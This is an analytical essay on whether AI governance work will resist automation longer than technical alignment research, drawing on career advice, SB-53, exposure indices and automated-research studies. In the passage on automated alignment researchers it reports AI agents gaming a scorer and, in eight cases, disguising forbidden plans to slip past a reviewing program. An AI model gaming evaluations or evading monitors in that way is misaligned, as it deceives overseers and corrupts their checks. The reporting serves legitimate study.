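# Whether governance and political work resists automation better than technical AI safety research

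## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and most people in it do one of two kinds of work. Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Governance work concerns the rules and institutions that bind AI developers, and includes policy analysis, drafting, advocacy, negotiation, decision-making and enforcement. As AI systems have become better at writing code and running experiments, some people in the field now think machines will soon do most of the technical research. They expect people to keep doing governance work for longer, because it depends on trust, institutions and legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it as binding, or in fact do accept it. If this view is right, people who want to reduce the risks from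 AI should move from research towards governance.

### A day of each kind of work

*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from the AI company Anthropic, describes alignment research as building and running machine learning experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems. Ethan Perez, one of ten researchers interviewed for *What is it like doing AI safety work*, would code an idea during the day, run it overnight on a cluster of GPUs (processors used to train AI models), and read the results the next morning to decide what to try next. Alex Turner estimated that a day of experiments included about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. Some of the work involves little code. John Wentworth spent days at a whiteboard with a colleague whose questions, he estimated, made him two to five times as productive at theory.

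Those interviews date from about 2022, before AI agents could write much of the code. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, writes in *How to get good at something useful*, part of its 2026 career guide, that the best models already complete short, real-world coding tasks better than most human experts.

One example of governance work is the job of a policy adviser at an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB-53, the California law of September 2025 that requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. In the last weeks before the legislative deadline, the adviser might have spent a day reading a definition that a developer's lobbyists wanted in the bill, telling the sponsoring senator's office what the change would do, redrafting a clause, and calling allied groups to ask whether they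 would still support a weaker text. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* reports that developers fought over definitions and scope until the final hours. Senator Scott Wiener's team gave up a requirement for third-party audits and limited the bill to the largest companies, and the governor's office stepped in during August to broker the final terms.

Some jobs belong to both fields. Technical AI governance is technical work that supports rules, such as testing what a model can do, accounting for the computing power that developers use, and writing standards. When the United States first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, the rule set a performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, within months Nvidia had a chip on the market for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification changed to fall just under the threshold. Working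 out a better threshold is governance work that takes engineering skills, and anyone who expects AI to take over research before governance has to decide whether to count such work as research or governance.

### The argument in four premises

1. AI will soon do most technical alignment research.
2. AI will automate governance work later, or less completely.
3. People should work where AI will not soon replace them.
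4. Governance work is worth doing at the margin: one more person in it does enough good to justify the move.

The conclusion is that the field should shift human effort from technical research to governance.

Most of the support for the premise about alignment research comes from forecasts about AI research in general. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi that many of the forecasters he judged to have the best track records saw perhaps a 10% chance of AI automating AI research and development that year. He also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. But a model that can raise a benchmark score unaided may still do poor safety research, which often has no such score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate experimental alignment work roughly as they evaluate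 normal science. He expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate, since the main way to test it is for humans to think about it.

There are two arguments for working where AI will not soon replace you. Todd's is economic. Automation lowers the value of the skills it covers and raises the value of the rest, so a worker should "ride the wave" and keep moving to whatever has become scarce. He repeated the point on a podcast in July 2026, and SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) summarises it as moving to whatever bottleneck AI cannot yet clear (a bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole process). The other argument, for people who care more about impact than wages, appears in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*. If AIs that pose little risk of seizing power can do alignment research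 later, the research a person does now adds less than it seems to, and anyone who plans to delegate in this way should discount its value accordingly. I think this discount applies only to research that can wait, and not to results people need before they can trust the AI researchers.

80,000 Hours reports a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. *AI policy in the US government*, also from 80,000 Hours, argues that carrying out a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than devising one, and that even junior staff have influence because decision-makers defer to experts. These are informed opinions about the value of additional governance work, and nobody has measured the effect of an extra advocate. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a bill can fail at a dozen points before becoming law, and that several groups may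 claim credit for the same success.

The advice to move into governance is also older than the worry about automation. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research* ("EAs" are effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) recommended technical work, but in May 2023 its writer reversed that recommendation and told most early-career readers to try governance. Governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so, and automation was not part of the reasoning. So the advice could be sound even if the claims about automation are false. Governance work might also resist automation for decades and still be a poor use of one more person's time.

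### Automation and assistance

Automation means that AI does the whole task. If a person still does part of it, the AI is assisting. For example, when a lawyer asks a model to draft a clause and then rewrites it, the model has assisted, however good its draft was.

The difference matters because assistance can increase the demand for people. Todd gives the example of radiologists. He cites a study in which Dhanoa and colleagues followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver for a month and found that interpreting images, the part AI does well, took 36.4% of their time. US employment of radiologists rose from 29,530 in May 2021 to 31,960 in May 2023. In a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, wages depend heavily on whether any tasks still need people. If AI goes from doing 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 to all of them in the early 2030s, wages rise tenfold until around 2037 and then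 crash to zero. If people stay necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. The simulation is hypothetical and does not specify which tasks make up the 1%.

This is a problem for the advice to leave technical research. As long as AI only assists with that research, the work left to people may become more valuable. Todd himself writes that as AI automates much of machine learning engineering, the parts only humans can do become worth more. In his guide, he calls technical AI safety one of the most valuable research fields in the world and reports that many promising ideas in it lack engineers. The four-premise argument draws on his work, but he does not tell technical researchers to leave.

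### What Todd says about government

The claim that governance will resist automation appears almost word for word in Todd (2025), *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (also on the 80,000 Hours site as *How not to lose your job to AI*). Todd lists "getting things done in government" among the skills most likely to gain value. "Citizens want real people making decisions", he writes, so the skill remains crucial "even if many civil service positions disappear". He adds that governments will be slow to adopt AI and face less market competition than firms do.

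In the 2026 guide, Todd limits the claim in time. He writes that even if AI takes over much routine analysis and bureaucracy, citizens will want decision-makers to be real people "for a while longer". He doesn't say how long, and he cites no survey or experiment on what citizens want.

Todd's claim is narrower than the premise it supports. Citizens who insist on a human minister may not care who wrote the minister's briefing. Todd himself thinks civil service jobs that consist of research briefs, advice and administration might shrink, while the number of senior and political posts might grow. Expecting the staff to remain human as well requires another reason. 80,000 Hours' guide to US government work offers one, pointing out that politicians lack the time to master every issue and rely on people they trust. This reason depends on trust between colleagues, so it could fail even if every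 voter wanted a human in office.

### Five reasons a task stays with a person

Todd lists several reasons why someone might want a person in the loop, including legal liability and the human touch. Governance work's resistance to automation comes from five sources, some of which are likely to last longer than others.

The simplest reason a task resists automation is that AI does it badly. Judging which concession will win a governor's signature is a plausible example. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, Wiener's more ambitious first attempt, in 2024 and signed SB-53 a year later, and nobody could have checked a forecast of either decision in advance. Todd explains that models improve fastest where a computer can grade an answer immediately, which isn't possible in political strategy. Much of a strategist's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and personal contact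 and never write it down. But this resistance weakens as models improve, and past predictions about where it would last have held up poorly. In 2017, Frey and Osborne listed social intelligence and creativity among the skills least open to automation, yet therapy is now a popular use of AI.

People may also prefer a person even when a machine would do the job as well. A voter might accept a new tax from an elected assembly but reject the identical tax from a piece of software. Better models do not remove this kind of preference, but price and habit can. Todd's own counterexample is wedding music. Most people would rather have a live musician, but most end up with a recording because it costs so much less. I expect price to matter less for a legislator's vote, since the salary is tiny compared with what the vote decides. It should matter a lot for a forty-page briefing, since few readers care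 whether a human wrote it.

Some rules also require that a person hold the job. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, which no AI system has. Such a rule stays in place however good models become, until someone with authority changes it. But the rule only reserves the job for a citizen, who can still have a model write a memo and then sign it, unless another rule forbids this.

Slow adoption can keep people in a job that AI could already do. For example, an agency that has not approved an AI tool will keep paying staff to summarise public comments by hand. But slow adoption does little more than delay automation, and better models could shorten the delay. Todd notes that an AI able to work like a remote employee would fit into existing routines and spread faster than earlier technologies did.

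Rivalry, which is missing from Todd's list, differs from the other four sources because it keeps the total amount of effort high without requiring that people supply it. Suppose the groups behind SB-53 had used AI to answer each proposed amendment within the hour. The developers' lobbyists could have done the same, and both sides would have needed as many capable people as before to get an edge. Better models do not weaken this effect, because both sides get them. But once AI can do the whole task, the two sides can match each other with no people involved, so rivalry protects human work only where one of the other four sources keeps people in it.

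### Six tasks inside governance work

These reasons apply to individual tasks, so "governance work" is too broad a category for the claim. The table below divides governance work into six tasks, and the last column is a first guess at what might keep each from being automated.

| Task | Example | What might keep it with people |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing | Finding out whether a chip can slip under an export threshold | AI does it badly; slow adoption |
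| Drafting | Writing the definition of the companies that a bill covers | AI does it badly; slow adoption |
| Advocating | Winning over a lawmaker's staff, holding a coalition together | Preference for a person; rivalry |
| Negotiating | Trading an audit requirement for a bill's survival | Preference for a person; rivalry; AI does it badly |
| Deciding | Signing or vetoing the bill | A rule; preference for a person |
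| Enforcing | Inspecting a developer's records, imposing a penalty | A rule for the penalty; for the inspection, AI does it badly |

One case can involve several of them. When OpenAI tried to change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated and imposed legal controls and safeguards. Advocacy groups briefed their offices and organised a coalition letter. The law gives the attorneys general the power to impose them, but anyone can explain what the restructuring would remove.

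The claim that governance work resists automation looks strongest for making decisions, because both rules and preferences favour having a human decide, and better models don't remove either. It looks weakest for analysis and drafting, which resist automation mostly because AI still does them badly. Whether the claim holds for advocacy and negotiation depends on whether officials continue to want to deal with people.

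This matters for anyone acting on the argument, because few people who leave alignment research will become governors. They are more likely to start at a think tank or in a junior policy job. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours warns that this work may be largely answering phones, though it provides tacit knowledge and contacts. Todd recommends the standard routes into policy for people who think they can get beyond entry-level and routine analysis positions.

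## How far results can be checked, in research and in politics

Work that is easy to check is easier to automate, for two reasons. First, models improve fastest on tasks with a quick and accurate score, as Todd noted, because developers train them by scoring their attempts and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Second, a manager who can test an answer in a minute can let a machine produce it, but one who would have to redo the work to find the mistakes saves little time by delegating. How easy work is to check depends on how soon the result of a check is available, how much effort and money the check takes, and how reliably it separates good work from bad.

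### Grading four pieces of work

| Piece of work | Wait for a verdict | Cost of the verdict | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-speed experiment | Minutes to hours | Computing time | High |
| Conceptual alignment argument | Weeks to years | Experts' attention | Low |
| Policy memo | Days for its facts, years for its advice | Low for facts, high for advice | High for facts, low for advice |
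| Vote count | Months or years | Almost nothing | Exact on the result, poor on what caused it |

In the training-speed experiment, researchers can determine whether a change helped by timing the training and testing the finished model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists one such contest, the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which the company Prime Intellect reports that its AI agents beat its human baseline.

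A conceptual argument, for instance that some training method would keep a very capable model honest, has no such test. Other researchers can review it, but their judgments are inconsistent even on ordinary papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Most NeurIPS papers contain experiments or proofs, so reviewers are unlikely to agree more often about a purely conceptual argument.

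A supervisor can check a memo's citations in an afternoon. Judging its advice means comparing what happens after someone follows it with what the alternative would have done, which nobody sees. A bill's vote count is public and exact, but it measures the result of the campaign as a whole. The tally on SB-53, for example, didn't show which phone call or dropped clause had mattered.

### Alignment research with a score

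The premise that AI will soon do most of the research has good support for some alignment problems, those where results can already be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold a fellowship.

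Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, write a short description of a method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and receive a score from a separate program that kept the test questions hidden. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a method that raised a model from 60 to 70 out of 100 would have closed a quarter of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls to zero if any one benchmark does not improve. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

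For each of the ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for the same benchmarks. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

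The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents would be worth using even if each of their ideas were worse.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the true gap is probably wider.

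People still had to choose the faults and build the tests. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents just one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it.

### Research without a score

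Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on research that had no numerical score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave an agent six days, GPU time and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper. Only one of the questions, about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting shifts in tabular data.

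The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did nearly all the engineering alone, including debugging GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study as needed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of the tabular question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

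The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

Still, the same model did well in one study and badly in the other. The most obvious difference is that only one study had a score, but the tasks also differed in size, with half an hour of training in one and a six-day project in the other. A reliable AI reviewer could make open-ended research scorable, because developers could train agents against its verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

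### Measures of how much research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, doing large chunks under close direction. It does not work without people in any measured area, so all of this is assistance, although supervising a task takes far less labour than doing it.

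The index has weaknesses as evidence about alignment research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. The index also covers all AI research, most of which aims to improve models. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for research and development, though some safety research needs little computing. The overall figure could therefore rise substantially even if alignment research changed little.

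METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to ability. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about the most METR's current tasks can measure, and METR calls longer estimates unreliable. A model that fails half the time also needs someone to catch its failures. And because METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score, even an accurate time horizon is little evidence of how well a model would do research that nobody knows how to score.

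METR has also investigated how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have shown most directly where people are still needed. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

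### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Code review is slow, but reviewers can usually find out whether they were right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this isn't true of much alignment research. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but their argument concerns those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

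A company that wants to know whether its next model is covertly pursuing a goal of its own cannot safely test the model in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how much those tests reveal about what the model would do in the dangerous situations, and no later result will correct that judgement in time to prevent harm.

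Someone also has to combine the evidence from separate papers. If ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion when their errors are independent. It rises to one in ten when they all rely on a single assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A reviewer who found no fault in any single paper could therefore still be far too confident that the model is safe.

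Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Copies of a model share their training and blind spots, so they can repeat the same error across a whole body of research. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

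Physicists gave up their belief in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, because later experiments contradicted it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the Institute, explains that alignment may not get this kind of correction, because researchers often cannot get direct feedback safely and must rely on indirect evidence. A company can let an AI trade with real money and learn from the losses, but it cannot test a superintelligence's alignment this way, because deploying a misaligned one would be catastrophic.

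Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go wrong, but they do not measure how often it does. Chen and colleagues' results don't refute the argument, because their benchmarks are, as they acknowledge, substitutes of this kind. Much depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to far more capable ones, which is the point of disagreement in the note.

The argument also concerns the quality of the research, which is separate from who does it. A company in a hurry could hand research to AI even if the results were hard to check, and it would have no reason to stop if it couldn't see the errors. AI would then do most alignment research, as the premise predicts, and people who could find the errors would be more valuable than before.

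### Which research speeds up first

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner forecasts the order in which areas of AI research will become ten times faster. He scored ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including quality of feedback and reliance on new insight, and took a weighted average. Research that makes models more capable averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Within safety, tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 5.93, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. On quality of feedback alone, alignment theory scored 1.38, compared with 9.12 for making training more efficient.

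Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and based the scores on his own judgement and that of several chatbots, so the decimals mean little. About 70% of alignment theory's total comes from needing little computing power, which means that extra labour would help if AI could supply any that was good enough. The forecast is also about speed, and a field can go ten times faster while people still work in it.

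The area of safety research that Wehner expects to speed up most is also the closest to governance, because regulators need tests for dangerous capabilities. Governance includes many other tasks with checkable results, such as adding up a developer's computing power or finding a broken cross-reference in a bill. A benchmark can score parts of policy analysis. So moving from technical research into governance could take someone from uncheckable work, such as alignment theory, to checkable work, such as summarising draft bills.

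### Messy jobs

The economist Luis Garicano suggests choosing work by a different property, whether it bundles many tasks that affect each other. *Take the Messy Job* (2026) contrasts these "messy" jobs with jobs built around one defined task, such as filling in tax forms. His example of a messy job is a factory's head of engineering, who hires people, chooses machines, and negotiates with workers and bosses over where the machines go. AI might do most of those tasks well one at a time but still be unable to persuade a manager on the factory floor to redesign a process. Garicano expects people with single-task jobs to become more productive, and richer, until AI needs no supervision and their work is worth nothing.

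The adviser working on SB-53 had a messy job, because changing a definition changed what allies would accept, which changed what the senator could trade away. A junior analyst who writes briefings all day has a tidier job, closer to the tax preparer's. But running an alignment project is also messy. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do each piece of engineering but failed at managing the project as a whole, such as noticing that the overall approach had stopped working. Garicano offers examples but no measurements. If he is right, messy jobs are a better choice than tidy ones in either field.

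### Whether politics gives worse feedback

A defender of governance work can reply that politics is harder to learn from than any research. Final votes are rare, they come months after most of the work, and many things change in between. California's governor vetoed SB-1047 and signed the narrower SB-53 a year later, but the politics of AI had also changed by then, so we can't tell from his two decisions which difference mattered. A model that had to learn strategy from such outcomes would have very little evidence to learn from.

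This reply is sound for strategy but weaker for the tasks that fill most working days, because a senator's office answers a draft within hours and the list of co-sponsors shows whether support is growing. Developers could also train a model to forecast votes, using thousands of past results. But a model that forecasts very well might still give bad advice about which clause to drop, because predicting a vote is different from knowing what would change it.

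Poor feedback also makes it harder for people to learn political strategy. A strategist who has worked on six bills has six outcomes to learn from, each confounded by other events. The lack of a clear measure of success slows AI's progress, but it doesn't show that human strategists are any good. An office that cannot tell good strategic advice from bad has little reason to pay more for advice from a person.

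Politics also allows more second attempts. A senator whose bill is vetoed can come back with a narrower one, whereas a company that wrongly judges a system safe and deploys it may not get another chance. Alignment research may therefore get worse feedback on its hardest questions than politics does. If bad feedback is a reason to expect AI to be slow at political strategy, the same reason applies to judging whether a powerful model is safe.

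## What occupational exposure measures say about policy work

Economists compare jobs by their exposure to AI, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or perform. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses. On one prominent score, built from records of what people do with a chatbot, political scientists rank ninth out of 785 American occupations, above data scientists. This seems to count against premise 2, the claim that AI will automate governance work later or less completely than alignment research, though how strongly depends on how researchers calculate the scores.

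### Splitting a job into tasks

The usual method is to split an occupation into tasks, rate each one, and add up the ratings. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 task descriptions for 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. Human annotators and GPT-4 then sorted the work into three classes:

- E1: a language model alone could cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality.
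- E2: a model could do so only with extra software built around it.
- E0: neither would save that much time.

The main score gives E2 tasks half weight, because someone still has to invest in the software:

exposure = (share of tasks rated E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks rated E2)

Eloundou and colleagues also report a low estimate, which gives E2 tasks no weight, and a high one, which gives them full weight. For the average occupation, the human ratings produce a low estimate of 0.14, a middle one of 0.30 and a high one of 0.46, so the weight given to E2 tasks can more than triple the result. Tasks that the database marks as core to a job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

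The weights can also change which of two jobs ranks higher. Here are two invented jobs, each with five tasks that I rated roughly as an annotator might have in 2023.

| Legislative aide | Rating | Machine-learning researcher | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise bills and reports | E1 | Write code for an experiment | E1 |
| Draft letters and speeches | E1 | Run experiments and fix crashes | E2 |
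| Check an amendment against existing law | E2 | Analyse the results | E2 |
| Negotiate wording with other offices | E0 | Search for earlier attempts at the problem | E2 |
| Meet constituents and lobbyists | E0 | Choose the next question | E0 |

If all tasks within a job count equally and E2 exposure gets half weight, the aide scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and the researcher scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The aide is more exposed if E2 gets no weight (0.4 to 0.2), and the researcher is more exposed if it gets full weight (0.8 to 0.6). Much of the software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists, including agents like those that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so full weight, which makes the researcher more exposed, seems closer to the truth today.

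The score also depends on how the task list is written. If the database marks the aide's negotiations and meetings as core tasks and the other three as supplemental, the aide's main score falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Splitting negotiations and meetings into two smaller tasks each would lower the score by the same amount, even though the aide's work would not change.

### What people asked Copilot to do

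*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records of what people did with AI instead of guesses about what it could do. The records were about 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half were drawn from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. GPT-4o matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, separating what the user was trying to do from what the chatbot did. For example, when someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user is resolving a computer problem and the chatbot is giving advice about technology.

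An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the chatbot's use. Its contribution is the product of three numbers: how important the activity is to the occupation, how often the chatbot completed it, and how often the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of it. If an activity makes up a quarter of a job, the chatbot completes it 90% of the time, and the chatbot could handle at least a moderate part of it in half of the conversations, it adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.11. The final score is the average of the results for users' goals and for the chatbot's actions.

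| Occupation or group | Score |
|---|---|
| Political scientists | 0.391 |
| Public relations specialists | 0.365 |
| Data scientists | 0.357 |
| Computer occupations (group average) | 0.29 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers (group average) | 0.17 |
| Top executives (group average) | 0.11 |

Computer and information research scientists, the closest official match for many machine-learning researchers, are not among the forty highest-scoring occupations, so they score at most 0.333. Tomlinson and colleagues caution that the absolute numbers depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold. The ranking is more robust, and it provides no evidence that policy analysis is less exposed than computer research.

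I would still not conclude that policy work is more exposed. The conversations date from 2024, before coding agents became widely useful, and Copilot did relatively badly at data analysis, which takes up much of a machine-learning researcher's time. The scores also depend on activities that many occupations share. A student who asks what a new law does can raise the score for political scientists, even if no political scientist uses the chatbot. And only 5,580 Americans worked as political scientists in 2023, so the official statistics must count many people who analyse policy under other titles.

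The low score for lawyers is also easy to misread, because it comes mostly from what people didn't ask Copilot to do. Across legal occupations, only about a third of the work, weighted by importance, matched activities that people often brought to the chatbot. When they did bring it legal activities, it completed 89% of the tasks, by the classifier's estimate. People may not have brought the rest of the work because the chatbot can't do it, or because lawyers don't take that work to a free chatbot.

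### The same exercise with Claude

In March 2026, Anthropic published a rival measure called observed exposure. It builds on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues by measuring which of the rated tasks people use Claude for at work. Tasks that people hand over to Claude count for more than tasks they do with its help. Computer and mathematical jobs can score high on this measure, since the 2023 ratings imply that AI could speed up 94% of their tasks. According to The Decoder, programmers and customer service workers ranked as the most exposed.

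Computing work ranks first among Claude's users, while political scientists rank above data scientists among Copilot's. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that Claude's users lean towards coding and mathematics. Copilot's were members of the public using a free tool. A comparison between policy work and research can therefore depend on which company's customers supplied the data.

The most detailed figures on Claude usage for political scientists' tasks come second-hand from the website Singulariki, which uses data from the January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. The site gives 23.9% for interpreting policies and legislation and 2.7% for drafting legislative proposals, speeches and policy papers. It is unclear what these are percentages of, so I would trust only their ranking.

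Later editions of the Index address some weaknesses of usage data. In January, Anthropic began adjusting exposure for how often Claude succeeds and how important each task is to the job, and found that success falls as tasks get longer. In a survey Anthropic reported in June, people said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. The survey measures opinion, and people who answer an AI company's questions are probably keener on AI than most, but the results suggest that low usage can understate what AI can do.

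### GDPval's version of government

A benchmark can avoid these problems by grading the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built tasks from their own jobs, and models' finished work was compared with that of experts. By late 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

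Government is one of the nine sectors, but its five occupations are compliance officers, administrative services managers, recreation workers, supervisors of police and detectives, and social workers for children, families and schools. Compliance officers come closest to governance work, because checking whether companies follow the rules is part of enforcement. The benchmark includes lawyers, under professional services, but no legislators, legislative aides or political scientists, so a high average score on its government tasks would be weak evidence about writing or passing AI laws.

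The tasks are also short and self-contained. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours of expert time and one reference file for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. A policy memo could fit that format, but the work on SB-53 could not, because each amendment depended on what other people had just agreed to.

### Legislators, their staff and lobbyists

The data are thinnest for legislators, who have the most formal power over AI law. O*NET's *Legislators* profile lists 30 tasks, including voting, negotiating with other parties and counting supporters before a vote, but the rest of the profile is incomplete and there are no plans to finish it. An analyst last updated the task list in 2006. The profile's employment and wage figures cover all 3.9 million top executives, most of whom run businesses. Tomlinson and colleagues' score of 0.11 for top executives is an average weighted by employment,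 so we can learn almost nothing about legislators from it.

The official definition of a legislator covers only elected members, not the staff who brief them and write their amendments. An aide who writes policy papers does much the same work as a political scientist, while one who mostly answers letters is closer to an office clerk. Grouping both as "legislative staff" would hide this difference, and the exposure studies have no score for that category.

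The US occupational classification has no separate category for lobbyists. The closest match is public relations specialists, whose exposure score of 0.365 covers jobs from publicist to press officer. Such a score could be accurate for drafting a lobbyist's briefing but badly wrong for getting a senator to read it.

The most recent official measure doesn't fill these gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five existing measures into four categories, from low to very high. One of the five measures scores jobs by the abilities they require, which the legislators' profile doesn't list. Where a measure has no score for an occupation, the Bureau estimates one from the other measures and from the occupation's broad group, which for legislators is management. An estimate for legislators could therefore mostly reflect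 what managers do.

The five measures are also not independent. One is Eloundou and colleagues' study, another applies that study's framework using an older model, and a third, Anthropic's, relies on the study's task ratings. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. The measures of what AI could do in theory are based on the technology of mid-2023 or earlier.

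### Meetings and standing

The legislators' task list includes attending receptions and dinners to "develop working relationships". An annotator would probably rate that task E0, since a model can't attend a dinner, and the formula would then add it to the other 29 tasks as though they were unrelated. But the dinner may help with a different task weeks later. A head count, for example, depends on colleagues' answers, and some colleagues will be franker with a person they know. The Bureau acknowledges that all five of its sources ignore such connections. Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* makes a similar point about writing reports, which draws on interpersonal judgement that a task description leaves out.

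Task ratings also leave out standing, the recognised position that gives a person's act its effect. A model could decide how to vote faster than a senator, but the vote counts only because an elected member casts it. Eloundou and colleagues rate tasks by whether AI saves time without lowering quality, and they count quality as equal if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The result depends heavily on the recipient. The reader of a background briefing might not care, but a coalition partner who expected a personal call might care a great deal.

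The ratings relied on guesses by annotators, many of whom had already reviewed GPT outputs for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the group lacked occupational diversity. Both human and GPT-4 raters tended to have trouble rating negotiations, meetings and decisions that call for human judgement. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the tasks on which the case for governance work most depends.

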